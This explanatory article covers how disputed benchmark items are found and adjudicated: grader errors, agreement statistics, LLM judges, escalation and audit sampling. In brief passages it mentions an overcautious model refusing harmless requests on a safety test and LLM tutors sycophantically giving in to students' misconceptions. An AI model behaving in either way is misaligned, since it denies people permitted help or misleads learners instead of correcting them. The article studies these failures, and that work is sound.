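# Human Adjudication of Disputed Benchmark Items

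## How benchmark answers are graded, and what can be disputed

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, has 2,500 questions in over 100 subjects. According to the research group Epoch AI, about 80% of them require an exact answer and the rest are multiple choice. A program usually grades the responses to a benchmark this large, and its grades are sometimes wrong or open to dispute. In human adjudication, reviewers settle these cases by examining the question, the response and the grade, then deciding whether the grade stands and whether the question can stay as it is.

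An item is one question or task together with whatever grades it. The item's answer key defines success, either with a reference answer such as "1/2" or with a set of tests for a piece of code. An automated grader checks the model's response against the key and produces a verdict, usually pass or fail. The reported score is usually the percentage of items that the model passed. Readers of a leaderboard see only that percentage, so they can't tell a mistake in the key or the grader from a mistake by the model.

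### Types of grader

String matching compares the text of the response with the text of the key. If the key is "1/2" and the model writes "0.5", a plain matcher marks a correct answer wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, uses this example to introduce the problem. Better matchers strip out formatting and then test whether two expressions are mathematically equal, but they are still brittle. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) reports cases in which a matcher accepted an expression but rejected the same expression with a full stop after it. Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of one configuration's failures.

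Unit tests grade code by running it. Suppose an item asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the key tests only that the list 3, 9, 4 gives 9 and the list 5 gives 5. A function that starts its running maximum at zero passes both tests. Given the list −2, −7, it wrongly returns 0, but neither test uses a list of negative numbers. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, also grades by running tests, both the project's existing ones and those the developers added with their own fix. *SWE-ABS* (2026) calls such tests necessary but insufficient, since a correct repair must pass them and a faulty one may pass too. But some tests check for behaviour that the item never asked for, so a correct repair can fail them.

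An LLM judge is a language model that receives the question, the answer key and the response, and decides whether the response matches the key. *Classroom Final Exam* (2026) instructs its judge to accept "0.5" for "1/2" and "100 cm" for "1 m". This method now works very well for short answers. MathArena, a platform that tests models on research mathematics, used a symbolic matcher until the problems became so hard that the matcher needed constant manual help. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that MathArena switched to an LLM judge in August 2026, and that the judge agreed with the true verdict for 99.65% of responses across all earlier editions. For formal proofs, MathArena uses Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean can verify that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person must still judge whether that statement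 captures the intended problem.

Some benchmarks have no automated grader. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as floor plans and animations, and human evaluators compare each result with the one a paid professional delivered. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, first tried detailed checklists but found that work could meet them and still fall short of professional standards. Their evaluators therefore answer the broader question of whether a reasonable client would accept the work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to automate this evaluation with an AI judge, which the team tuned to match human verdicts on older models and then applied to newer ones. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human evaluators, and gave Opus 4.8 a pass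 rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.33%. However, it ranked the models in nearly the right order.

Human graders also make mistakes. An LLM judge and a human annotator disagreed on five of 100 responses to another of MathArena's benchmarks. When Dekoninck and colleagues rechecked those five, they found that the human had been wrong in three.

### False rejection and false acceptance

A false rejection is a correct response graded as a fail, and a false acceptance is a wrong response graded as a pass. Papers often call these "false negatives" and "false positives", respectively, but not all follow this convention. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) treats an unmet criterion as the "positive" case, so its false positives are false rejections.

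The most common type of grading error depends on the grader. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based matchers almost never accept a wrong answer in mathematics but reject 7% to 14% of correct ones on average, and that they reject about half of correct answers to general science questions. Unit tests more often make the opposite error of accepting faulty code, though a badly written test suite can reject nearly everything.

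The effect on a score is easy to work out if errors depend on nothing except whether the response is correct. Let *a* be the share of wrong responses that the grader accepts and *r* the share of correct responses that it rejects. Then:

reported score = *a* + (1 − *a* − *r*) × true score

In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, on a set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based matcher accepted no wrong answers (*a* = 0) and rejected 10.4% of correct ones (*r* = 10.4%), while an LLM judge had *a* = 33.6% and *r* = 16.2%. If two models are truly right on 60% and 80% of items, the matcher would report 53.8% and 71.7%. The judge would report 63.7% and 73.8%, shrinking the gap from 20 points to about 10. MathArena's judge, with an error rate under half a percent, would barely change either model's score. These calculations assume that grading errors affect both models at the same rates,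 which is rarely true. If one model usually ends its answers with a full stop and another does not, a matcher that rejects the full stop penalises only the first, and the ranking can change.

False rejections are also easy to mistake for model failures. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in a grading suite for software tasks. Of these defects, 24 rejected correct work, and the suite's developers had at first blamed the model in all but one of the 28 cases.

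### What a reviewer can change

A reviewer who disagrees with a verdict can override it, replacing only that verdict with a human one. On a benchmark of 500 items, this changes one model's score by 0.2 percentage points and doesn't affect the other models' scores. The reviewer can instead change the item or its answer key, but then the verdicts for every model that attempted the item may no longer be correct.

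Correcting an answer key can change the scores of several models at once, as it did for RuleArena Tax. The benchmark's 300 items ask how much tax someone owes. On one line of the tax form, the filer must enter zero if a subtraction comes out negative, but the program that generated the keys skipped that instruction. In one item, the key was a refund of $387, but applying the instruction gives $703 owed. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) restored the instruction, which changed 27 keys, and re-graded the stored responses of three models. Haiku 5.5 went from 209 passes to 224, GPT6 Luna from 241 to 261, and Gemma 4 31B from 195 to 220. Haiku also lost a pass, because one of its responses had reached the old key through errors that cancelled out. If someone had instead disputed a single Haiku verdict and won an override, the other two models would have kept their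 unfair fails.

A fault in the grader's code also affects every model, even when the items and answer keys are sound. Xiao and Cai found that a scorer for another set of tax questions deleted decimal points before reading the number, so $259,487.13 became 25,948,713. It also marked every exact answer of zero wrong. With both faults fixed, the same three models went from 8 or 9 passes out of 96 to between 87 and 91.

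Evaluators can regrade stored responses after correcting an answer key or a grader, but they need new responses after rewording a question because the models answered the old wording.

### Four sources of dispute

The simplest kind of dispute is over a wrong answer key. Suppose an item asks how many edges a cube has, and the key is 8. A cube has 8 corners and 12 edges, so one competent reviewer can settle the matter. Wrong keys are common. *SALUS* (2026) checked items that ask a model to turn a plain question into a database query, and 134 of the 166 errors it counted were reference queries that did not answer the question. Such mistakes also spread when benchmark designers reuse old items. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces errors in later benchmarks back to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems.

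Tests, like answer keys, can be wrong. A hidden test that requires an exact error message the item never mentions will fail correct code. Audits of SWE-bench have found such tests, and repairs can introduce more. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that when the SWE-ABS developers wrote new tests to strengthen the benchmark, they found that some of those tests were tied to the reference solution in 53 of 500 tasks.

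An ambiguous item has more than one reasonable reading, and the readings lead to different answers. The key for "How many days are there between 3 March and 10 March?" is 7, but someone who counts only the days after 3 March and before 10 March can reasonably answer 6. Because the key fits only one of these readings, Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, count a response as correct if it fits any reasonable reading. In the *SALUS* data, 14 of the 166 errors were ambiguous questions.

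When a standard is vague, everyone understands the words, but there is no clear line between pass and fail. Suppose an item asks for a short note declining an invitation, and a response runs to 120 words. Graders know what "short" means but could disagree about whether the response qualifies. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, give the example of "tall", which refers to a single property although no particular height marks where it begins. Listing the possible readings helps with the dates in March but not with the note, which needs a word limit.

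Experts can disagree about an answer even when the question is clear and they have read it correctly. For example, an item might describe an adult with uncomplicated appendicitis and ask whether to offer surgery or antibiotics first. Two surgeons who know the same trials may answer differently because one worries more about the operation and the other about the illness coming back. Either answer in the key would reflect only one side of an unresolved disagreement.

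A split between reviewers is weak evidence of real disagreement until someone has ruled out more mundane explanations. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), which deals with errors in medical text, points out that an annotator may have missed information or entered the wrong label. An underspecified item can also split reviewers. For *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a corrected benchmark of data-engineering tasks, three data engineers independently wrote queries for 30 table columns whose answer keys looked wrong. They agreed so little that the team could not defend any single correction. The engineers may have had different professional views, or the task descriptions may have left too much open.

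### Measuring agreement: Cohen's kappa

Two reviewers who flip coins will agree half the time, so a raw percentage of agreement flatters them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each kept their own overall rate of "correct" and "wrong" but handed out the labels at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and a negative value is worse than chance. Suppose two reviewers each judge the same 100 responses:

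| | B: correct | B: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| A: wrong | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 35 = 80 responses, so observed agreement is 0.80. By chance, both would mark a response correct 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 of the time and wrong 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 of the time, so expected agreement is 0.50. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

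Published figures are in a similar range. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59. The two *SALUS* reviewers agreed on 86.24% of 298 items, for a kappa of about 0.73. The drop from raw agreement to kappa can be much larger. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers, and found that 85% agreement with people corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. Some of that gap may arise because the raw figure excludes ties.

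Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every verdict is the same. If two reviewers each pass 90 of 100 responses but fail entirely different ones, they agree on 80, as before, but chance agreement is now 0.82 and kappa is −0.11. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) calls this the kappa paradox. A low kappa on such data may mean only that there were few fails to agree about. The raw percentage is no more informative in these cases. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index agreed more than 94% of the time, but the best agent passed only 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and two people who each passed 2.5% at random would agree on 95%. Their agreement rate on the projects that at least one of them passed would be more useful.

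### The possible outcomes

Once reviewers have examined an item they can do one of five things with it. The examples below use the invented items from above.

| Outcome | Example | What happens to scores |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The key for the cube is already 12 | Nothing |
| Widen the accepted set | Accept both 6 and 7 for the dates | Re-grade stored responses |
| Repair | Change the cube's key from 8 to 12, or give the note a word limit | Re-grade for a new key; collect new responses for new wording |
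| Remove | Drop the appendicitis item | Recalculate over fewer items |
| Mark as undecided | Flag the appendicitis item until specialists have looked at it | Report it separately, or state how the score treats it |

A review can leave a disputed item unchanged. Xiao and Cai considered reversing the answer key for one item in ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents, but concluded on a closer reading that the complaint was mistaken.

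The accepted set is the list of answers that count as correct. Its usual flaw is that it leaves out some correct answers. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) measured this for test suites written by language models. The solutions these suites accepted were almost always correct, but the suites accepted only 4% to 44% of the correct solutions.

Removing an item is appropriate when no answer key for it is defensible, and *ELT-Bench-Verified* removed all 30 of its disputed columns. The drawback is that the benchmark then covers a slightly different set of tasks, and Xiao and Cai ask anyone who excludes items to report the number of items before and after. Designers can also flag disputed items or publish them separately. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, had inconsistent labels on 57 of 1,500 items; it removed 21 and kept the other 36 with a flag. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*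 (2026), a benchmark on financial misinformation, took unresolved items out of the main set and published them separately as hard cases.

Sometimes "undecided" is the only label an adjudicator can justify. In PolicyGuardBench, a model judges whether a sequence of actions broke a written policy. Xiao and Cai found 279 groups of items in the benchmark with identical text but opposite answer keys. If the text is the only evidence, at least one key in each group must be wrong. Xiao and Cai left these conflicts unresolved because nothing in the text shows which key that is.

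## Finding the items that need human review

Few teams can check a whole benchmark by hand. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, give the example of MMLU, which has 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Grading errors add to the work because reviewers have to read the models' responses as well as the questions to find them. Benchmark maintainers therefore compute signals for every item, such as failures by strong models or disagreement between LLM judges, and have people review only the items that stand out. Every signal misses some faults, so a careful review also includes some unflagged items.

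### Items that strong models fail

If the ten strongest models all fail an item, the item may be very hard, or its key may be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* measured how often the key was wrong in such cases, using responses from 114 models to about 21,000 items. Of the 200 items that the ten strongest models failed most consistently, 91.5% had a wrong key, excluding items with no single best answer. OpenAI used a similar signal to choose 138 SWE-bench problems for an audit.

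The paper's own method does slightly better. It first estimates each model's ability, using only items that better models tend to pass more often. It then holds those estimates fixed and fits two curves to each item. Under the first curve, an extremely strong model would always match the key, and under the second it never would. If the second curve fits better, the item goes on the review list. This raised precision in the top 200 to 95.0%. But the method needs many models. With only seven, its precision in the top 100 was 71%, compared with 75% for counting failures.

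The method flagged 874 items, and 81% of them, about 710, had a wrong key or no single best answer. Only 3% of the unflagged items had these faults, but there were about 18,300 unflagged items, so the method missed roughly 550 faulty ones. These figures are approximate because another model, GPT-5.4, decided which keys were wrong, and people checked only some of the top items.

This signal misses a wrong key that every model matches, because the item looks easy. It can also flag a sound item when strong models converge on a tempting wrong answer while weaker ones guess at random, since the pattern of passes and fails is then the same as for a wrong key. Someone has to work out the answer to tell these two cases apart.

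### The statistics in *Fantastic Bugs*

Truong and colleagues use the responses of all the models, weak ones included. They start with a table that has one row per model and one column per item, with a 1 for each pass and a 0 for each fail. The data came from HELM, a public leaderboard, and covered between 40 and 91 models per benchmark. They then calculate three statistics for each item:

- **Item-total correlation** is the correlation between passing the item and the model's total score.
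- **Average tetrachoric correlation** compares the item with every other item. It treats each pass or fail as a hidden continuous score cut off at a threshold, and estimates how strongly the hidden scores for two items are correlated. If *a* models pass both items, *d* fail both, and *b* and *c* pass only one or the other, the correlation has the same sign as *ad* − *bc*.
- **The scalability coefficient** adds up the item's covariances with all the other items and divides the sum by the amount of variation that chance alone would produce.

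All three should be positive for a sound item, or at least not negative. The argument starts from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score. If that number really contains everything the benchmark can reveal about a model's ability, then two models with the same number of passes must count as equally able, whichever items they passed. Assuming also that a model's results on different items are independent once its ability is fixed, this is possible only if the items measure a single ability and follow the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing:

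P(model *i* passes item *j*) = σ(θᵢ − zⱼ)

Here θᵢ is model i's ability, zⱼ is item j's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Greater ability raises the chance of passing every item. Models that pass a given item are therefore more able on average, so they are more likely to pass any other item and to have a high total score.

A wrong key reverses this pattern. Suppose six models have total scores of 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40. If the top four pass an item and the bottom two fail, the item-total correlation is 0.83. Now suppose the key is wrong. The top four models answer correctly but fail, and the bottom two pass because they give the same wrong answer as the key. The correlation becomes −0.83, and the item goes to the top of the review list.

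To test the method, Truong and colleagues ranked the items in nine benchmarks by tetrachoric correlation and had people with relevant expertise check the 50 most suspicious items in each. In the best case, 42 of the 50 (84%) had a real flaw. In ThaiExam, for example, software that read the questions from images had mistaken the Thai numeral seven for a three, which removed the correct answer from the options. Some MMLU questions had lost their correct option when someone cut five choices down to four. In AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, one prompt used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that misunderstood it and wrote about actual birds scored higher.

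A sound item can correlate negatively with the total score if the benchmark measures abilities that trade off against each other. For example, a safety test might consist mostly of requests that a model should refuse, with a few harmless requests that it should answer. An overcautious model would pass most of the test but fail the harmless requests, so those items would look faulty. A flag is therefore only a reason to examine an item more closely.

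The statistics also miss faults. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an earlier audit had marked 88 of 997 questions as ambiguous or wrongly keyed. Each of the three statistics ranked many of these near the top, and all three beat simpler measures such as the variance in models' answers. But their detection rates soon fell, and they flagged different questions. Flagging an item when any one of the three looked abnormal eventually found more faults than flagging it only when all three did. An expert guided by the statistics also found 16 faulty questions that the earlier audit had missed. Such faults can greatly change a model's rank, as when revising GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-last to second.

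Precision on GSM8K rose with the number and variety of models. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations and adding new models every quarter. A new benchmark won't have results from that many models, so its designers will need other signals at first.

### A first pass by an LLM judge

Even a short list of suspicious items takes time to review, so Truong and colleagues also tried having an LLM judge read the items first. The judge receives the question, the answer key and several models' responses. It labels the question valid or invalid, assigns any invalid question to one of three categories (ambiguous question, wrong key or grading fault) and writes a short justification. A person then checks the judge's reasoning, which is quicker than reviewing the item without it.

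They tested this on the first 100 questions of GSM8K, with OpenAI's o1 as the judge. Human reviewers found that about 30 of the questions were invalid. About 28 of these (93.3%) had grading faults, one was ambiguous, and one had a wrong answer key. One question asked for the total price of 20 popsicles at $0.25 and 4 ice cream bars at $0.50. The grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although the question wrote prices with two decimal places. The grader also took the last number in a response as the answer, so a correct response could fail if it ended by restating a number from the question.

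Someone who reread only the questions and keys would have missed nearly all of these faults.

The reported precision of the judge's first pass was 98%. This is hard to reconcile with the other numbers, because with only 30 invalid questions to find, a single false alarm would lower precision to 97%. The figure may be the share of all 100 questions that the judge classified correctly. Either way, the judge did well on a benchmark of easy problems that it could solve itself. Stanford AI Lab notes in its summary of the work that the judge can find ambiguous questions and wrong keys effectively if the benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models already score close to 100%. On harder benchmarks, a judge that can't solve a problem has less basis for calling the key wrong.

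### Disagreement between judges

Running two LLM judges on every response gives another signal, since at least one of them must be wrong when they disagree about a clear-cut answer. In *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025), two fairly small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, each compare a response with the reference answer. Their verdict is final if they agree. Otherwise, GPT-3.5-turbo also gives a verdict and the majority wins. The design copies the common practice of asking a third expert to settle a dispute between two human annotators, but no person takes part in the grading. Three graduate students graded the responses separately for comparison with the system's verdicts.

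The third judge raised Cohen's kappa with the human majority from 0.467 to 0.773 on AmbigQA, a question-answering dataset. The system needed it when the first two judges disagreed, which happened on up to 20.3% of responses in TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and up to 44.3% in FreshQA, which asks about recent events. If people replaced the third judge, they would have to read almost half of some models' FreshQA responses.

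Stronger judges disagree less, but a large benchmark still produces many disputes. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specification design, collected nine LLM judgments on each of 39,698 grading decisions. All nine agreed on 85.79% of them, so people would have to review about 5,600 decisions to cover every split vote. The team could instead send only close votes for review, but it would then have to trust the judges' majority on the other split votes.

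Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than it seems, because they can share a mistake. The reference answer to a FreshQA question about the date of the last game between the Patriots and the Dolphins was November 24, 2024. A model answered January 1, 2023, and the judge passed it, saying the dates matched. If a second judge had made the same error, the response would have passed without further review. In *SLR-Eval*, two human reviewers agreed on 763 decisions, and the majority of the nine LLM judgments contradicted them on about 32 of those (4.2%).

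Judges that tend to side with the benchmark can be especially poor at finding its faults. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested a panel of three LLMs on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark in which a model must pick the acceptable sentence from each pair. The panel flagged 1.7% of the pairs, while 5.5% were faulty according to human judgements. Even if every flag was right, the panel found less than a third of the faulty pairs. In the same paper, LLMs that rated the sentences instead of choosing between them flagged between 5.4% and 23.2% of good pairs. Deleting every flagged pair would therefore remove many good ones, and the loss would not be random.

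### Escalating when the judge is unsure

A single judge's confidence can also help identify items for review. A common rule is to accept the verdict when confidence is high and ask a person otherwise. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) tests a version of this rule in which a stronger model replaces the person. JEV, a commercial judge from TypeSafe AI, gives a probability for each possible verdict and no explanation. The largest probability serves as its confidence. If this reaches a set threshold, JEV's verdict stands. Otherwise, GPT-6 Astra judges the item without seeing JEV's answer, and its verdict is final. GPT-6 Astra costs 277 times as much per verdict as JEV, so calling it less often saves money.

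In the main test, the judge had to pick the better response in each of 1,610 pairs. With a threshold of 0.9, JEV's verdict was final for 68.5% of pairs, and the 31.5% that went to GPT-6 contained 85% of JEV's errors. The combined system agreed with the benchmark labels on 93.4% of pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. A person in GPT-6's place would have had about 500 pairs to review. Li and colleagues mention a final human review as a possible extension but did not test one.

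The workload varied greatly between tasks. On RewardBench, which mostly covers ordinary chat, safety and reasoning, JEV passed on 25% of pairs. On JudgeBench, which has harder problems in mathematics, code and logic, it passed on 65%. A team should therefore set the threshold on labelled items from its own benchmark, and Li and colleagues suggest about 100 of them. For each item, let *d* be 1 if the combined system is right and GPT-6 alone is wrong, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 if they are both right or both wrong. The rule is to choose the threshold that escalates the fewest items while satisfying

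mean(*d*) − 1.645 × *s* / √*n* ≥ −0.02

where *s* is the standard deviation of *d* and *n* is the number of items. This gives reasonable assurance that the system loses no more than two percentage points of accuracy. A simpler rule, requiring only that the average loss in the sample stay within two points, exceeded the limit in 40% to 50% of simulations, compared with about 5% for the stricter rule. On two new tasks where JEV was weak, the stricter rule chose thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99. The system then matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it had to escalate 74% of pairs.

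*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human-labeled items to set a threshold that, with high probability, keeps the judge's error rate below a chosen limit among the verdicts it gives. If the judge is unsure, it searches the web, and if it is still unsure, it abstains and flags the item for human review. The paper's experiments left out the flagged items, so the human review remains untested. The guarantee covers the overall error rate and does not identify which verdicts are wrong. With a 2% limit, 200 of 10,000 accepted verdicts could still be wrong.

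Reviewing only the items on which a judge had low confidence misses the mistakes it makes confidently. Among pairs on which JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, Li and colleagues found that it was wrong on 7.9% when the worse response was more elaborately written, compared with 1.5% when the better response was. All three judges they tested on long answers without a reference text did little better than chance, agreeing with 53.5% to 56% of human labels, yet their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) found that when a judge must pick the best of several responses, higher confidence no longer reliably means closer agreement with people as the number of responses grows.

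### Confident answers that the key marks wrong

If a strong model is confident in an answer that the key marks wrong, the key is worth rechecking. This method also works when the model is a judge, because the benchmarks that test judges have keys too. On HaluEval, where the judge decides whether evidence supports an answer, GPT-6 was at least 90% confident in 2,883 of its verdicts, and the benchmark marked 296 of those wrong.

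Li and colleagues used human reviewers to check how many such errors were real. From a subset of 990 items, they took all 163 where JEV or GPT-6 contradicted the benchmark's label, and added 20 where both judges matched it. One team member decided all 183 without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. Claude Fable 5.1 then made a second pass, and one of the authors settled the 39 items where it disagreed with the team member. The final human verdict was indecisive for 36 items, for instance because both responses were acceptable.

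On HaluEval, contradiction by both judges was a very good signal that a label was wrong. It occurred on 26 items, and the human reviewers sided with the judges on 24 of them. In 23 of those 24, the label was "unsupported" although the evidence supported the answer. Correcting the labels raised JEV's accuracy on the HaluEval subset from 87.5% to 95.8% and GPT-6's from 86.7% to 98.3%.

The reviewers sided with the judges less often on the other benchmarks: on 5 of 14 such items in RewardBench and 1 of 15 in JudgeBench, where most of the rest were indecisive. When two strong models agree with each other but not with the key, there is therefore good reason to review the item, but how often the models are right depends heavily on the benchmark.

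The review also changed the comparison between the judges. For each item on which the two judges disagreed, Li and colleagues counted +1 if the human verdict favoured JEV, −1 if it favoured GPT-6 and 0 if it was indecisive. They divided each benchmark's total by the number of items in its subset. On JudgeBench, for example, the human verdict favoured JEV on one item and GPT-6 on 57, which gives (1 − 57) / 350 = −16.0%.

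| Benchmark | Items | Human verdicts for JEV / GPT-6 / neither | JEV minus GPT-6, original labels | JEV minus GPT-6, human verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 400 | 5 / 17 / 7 | −1.3 points | −3.0 points |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 1 / 57 / 11 | −14.6 points | −16.0 points |
| HaluEval | 240 | 2 / 8 / 0 | +0.8 points | −2.5 points |

GPT-6 improved relative to JEV on every benchmark, and on HaluEval it overtook JEV, which had held a small lead. The changes are modest, and a single team made all the decisions, but these shifts show that faulty labels can hide a real difference between two systems.

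### User reports and bug bounties

People who use a benchmark sometimes report faults in it. They may notice faults that no automated signal would, such as a key that every model matches but a specialist knows to be out of date. Reports should turn up more false rejections than false acceptances, because a developer has a reason to dispute an item their model failed but little reason to mention a faulty key that let it pass. They should also turn up more faults in popular benchmarks than in obscure ones. Nobody outside the organisation that holds a private test set can report faults in it.

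A bug bounty pays for each confirmed fault, which gives people a reason to search items they would otherwise ignore. But it produces only a list of faults, so the organisers can't use the results to estimate how many remain unless participants also record which items they examined and found sound.

### Why undisputed verdicts need checking

All of these methods leave some verdicts unexamined. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) shows how many errors can remain among them. The study tested whether LLM tutors stand by a correction when a student pushes back. In each conversation, the student states a misconception, the tutor replies, and the student presses the tutor to agree, perhaps by citing class notes or asking not to be told they are wrong. A tutor that gives in fails for sycophancy. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as both the tutors and the judges.

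The judges disagreed on 530 of the 4,529 usable responses. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed all 530 and found sycophancy in 520. They also reviewed a random sample of 100 responses on which the judges had agreed, two of which were unusable because of technical problems. They changed 10 of the other 98 from a pass to a fail, and would have missed these errors if they had reviewed only the disputed responses.

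That is an error rate of 10.2%, but a sample this small leaves a lot of uncertainty. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 10/98, *n* = 98 and *z* = 1.96, the 95% interval runs from 5.6% to 17.8%. Counting all 100 sampled responses would make it 5.5% to 17.4%.

The judges agreed on 3,999 of the 4,529 responses and disagreed on the other 530. Applying the 10.2% rate to all 3,999 gives about 410 wrong verdicts, with a range of roughly 225 to 710. Based on the two judges' flag rates, both judges failed about 110 of these responses, and leaving those out lowers the estimates by only about 3%. The undisputed responses therefore probably included hundreds of missed failures, perhaps almost as many as the 520 failures that reviewers found among the disputed ones. Of these missed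 failures, the study's published sycophancy rate of 14.1% includes only the ten found in the sample.

The judges' agreement meant little because one of them, GPT-5.2, rarely flagged anything. It flagged none of the 2,263 responses it had written as a tutor, and it missed 200 of 210 sycophantic responses from Claude, most of which the other judge caught. When one judge passes nearly everything, the verdict effectively depends on the other. Comparing how often each judge flags a response would reveal this problem before any human review.

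Some of the ten changed verdicts may reflect a stricter standard rather than clear mistakes by the judges. The line between a kind correction and giving in is vague, and the two authors drew it themselves, so a different team might have changed more or fewer verdicts.

### Drawing an audit sample

An audit sample is a set of verdicts chosen at random for humans to check, whether or not anyone has disputed them. Because the selection is random, a team can use it to estimate the error rate for verdicts that no one has checked. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a study of judges that check answers against source documents, instead reviewed 88 cases chosen to explain why the judges seemed to raise false alarms. The paper notes that such a targeted review can explain the false alarms but can't estimate how common they are.

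*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), which describes an AI system for analysing brain scans, gives a simple example of a random audit. The team checked 20% of its graded results by hand, 272 in all. They questioned 11 verdicts, each by one step on the grading scale, such as "wrong" instead of "partly right". In most of these cases the judge had been too strict, so the system's reported gains were more likely to be too low than too high. All 11 came from one benchmark, which supplied 245 of the sampled results. Another benchmark supplied only 12, all of which were confirmed, but that is too few to provide much assurance.

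The same caution applies to the 20 undisputed items that Li and colleagues included in their review. People confirmed the label on 18, were undecided on two and overturned none. But if 14% of such labels were wrong, a random sample of 20 would contain no wrong labels about 5% of the time.

The right sample size depends on how precise the estimate must be. If the true error rate is around 10%, checking 100 verdicts gives a margin of about 6 percentage points either way, 400 gives about 3, and 1,600 gives about 1.5. Halving the margin requires checking four times as many verdicts. Rare errors also need larger samples, because at an error rate of 1%, a reviewer would expect to find only one mistake in 100 verdicts.

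A team can get more from the same number of human checks by also using the LLM judge's verdicts. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes that the judge rate every item and people rate a planned subsample. The paper shows how to calculate the number of human ratings needed, based on how well the judge's ratings predict them.

The subsample should cover different types of item separately, because a judge can be reliable on one type and poor on another. The paper cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and LLMs ranged from a weighted kappa of 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of a response. (Weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement.) It also makes sense to sample passes and fails separately. In the tutoring study, a random 100 of the agreed verdicts would contain only about three fails, too few to show whether the judges were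 also failing good responses.

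## Deciding when a human should overrule the automated grader

A reviewer can settle most disputed items by asking whether a competent person who had only the model's information would accept the response as meeting the stated task. If the answer contradicts the automated grader's verdict, the reviewer should overrule the grader.

"Only the model's information" means that a reviewer can't take extra requirements from the answer key, the hidden tests or the reference solution. The reviewer can still use any method to check whether a response is correct, including consulting a textbook or running code for several hours. "The stated task" means that a reviewer can't fail a response for omitting something the task didn't require, or pass an impressive response that doesn't complete the task.

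Reviewers have usually seen the answer key before they judge a response, which can bias them. Someone who has just read the official fix for a bug, and seen that it adds a function with a certain name, will tend to find a response without that function incomplete. To guard against this, reviewers can read the item and the response and write down a verdict before opening the key.

### Six common disputes

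The table applies the question to six invented disputes.

| Dispute | Example | Automated verdict | Reviewer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | The key says a cube has 8 edges; the response says 12 | Fail | Pass, then correct the key |
| Equivalent answer in another form | The key is "1/2"; the response is "0.5" | Fail | Pass, unless the question asked for a fraction |
| Test of an unstated detail | A function works, but the hidden test calls it by another name | Fail | Pass |
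| Test of an unrequested feature | The item asks for a sorted list; the test also expects duplicates to be gone | Fail | Pass |
| Weak test | A function for the largest number returns 0 for the list −2, −7 | Pass | Fail |
| Unforeseen solution | The key expects a password reset; the response restores access with a recovery code | Fail | Pass if the rules allow recovery codes |

An unstated requirement is fair if a competent person would infer it. Suppose every function in a codebase stores times in UTC, and a user asks for a new function that records logins. A response that records local time should fail even though the request didn't mention time zones, because anyone who read the neighbouring code would have known to use UTC. But it would be unfair to require the name that a developer later chose for a new helper function, because nobody could infer it from the existing code. On software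 items, the reviewer therefore has to look at the surrounding code before calling a requirement unfair.

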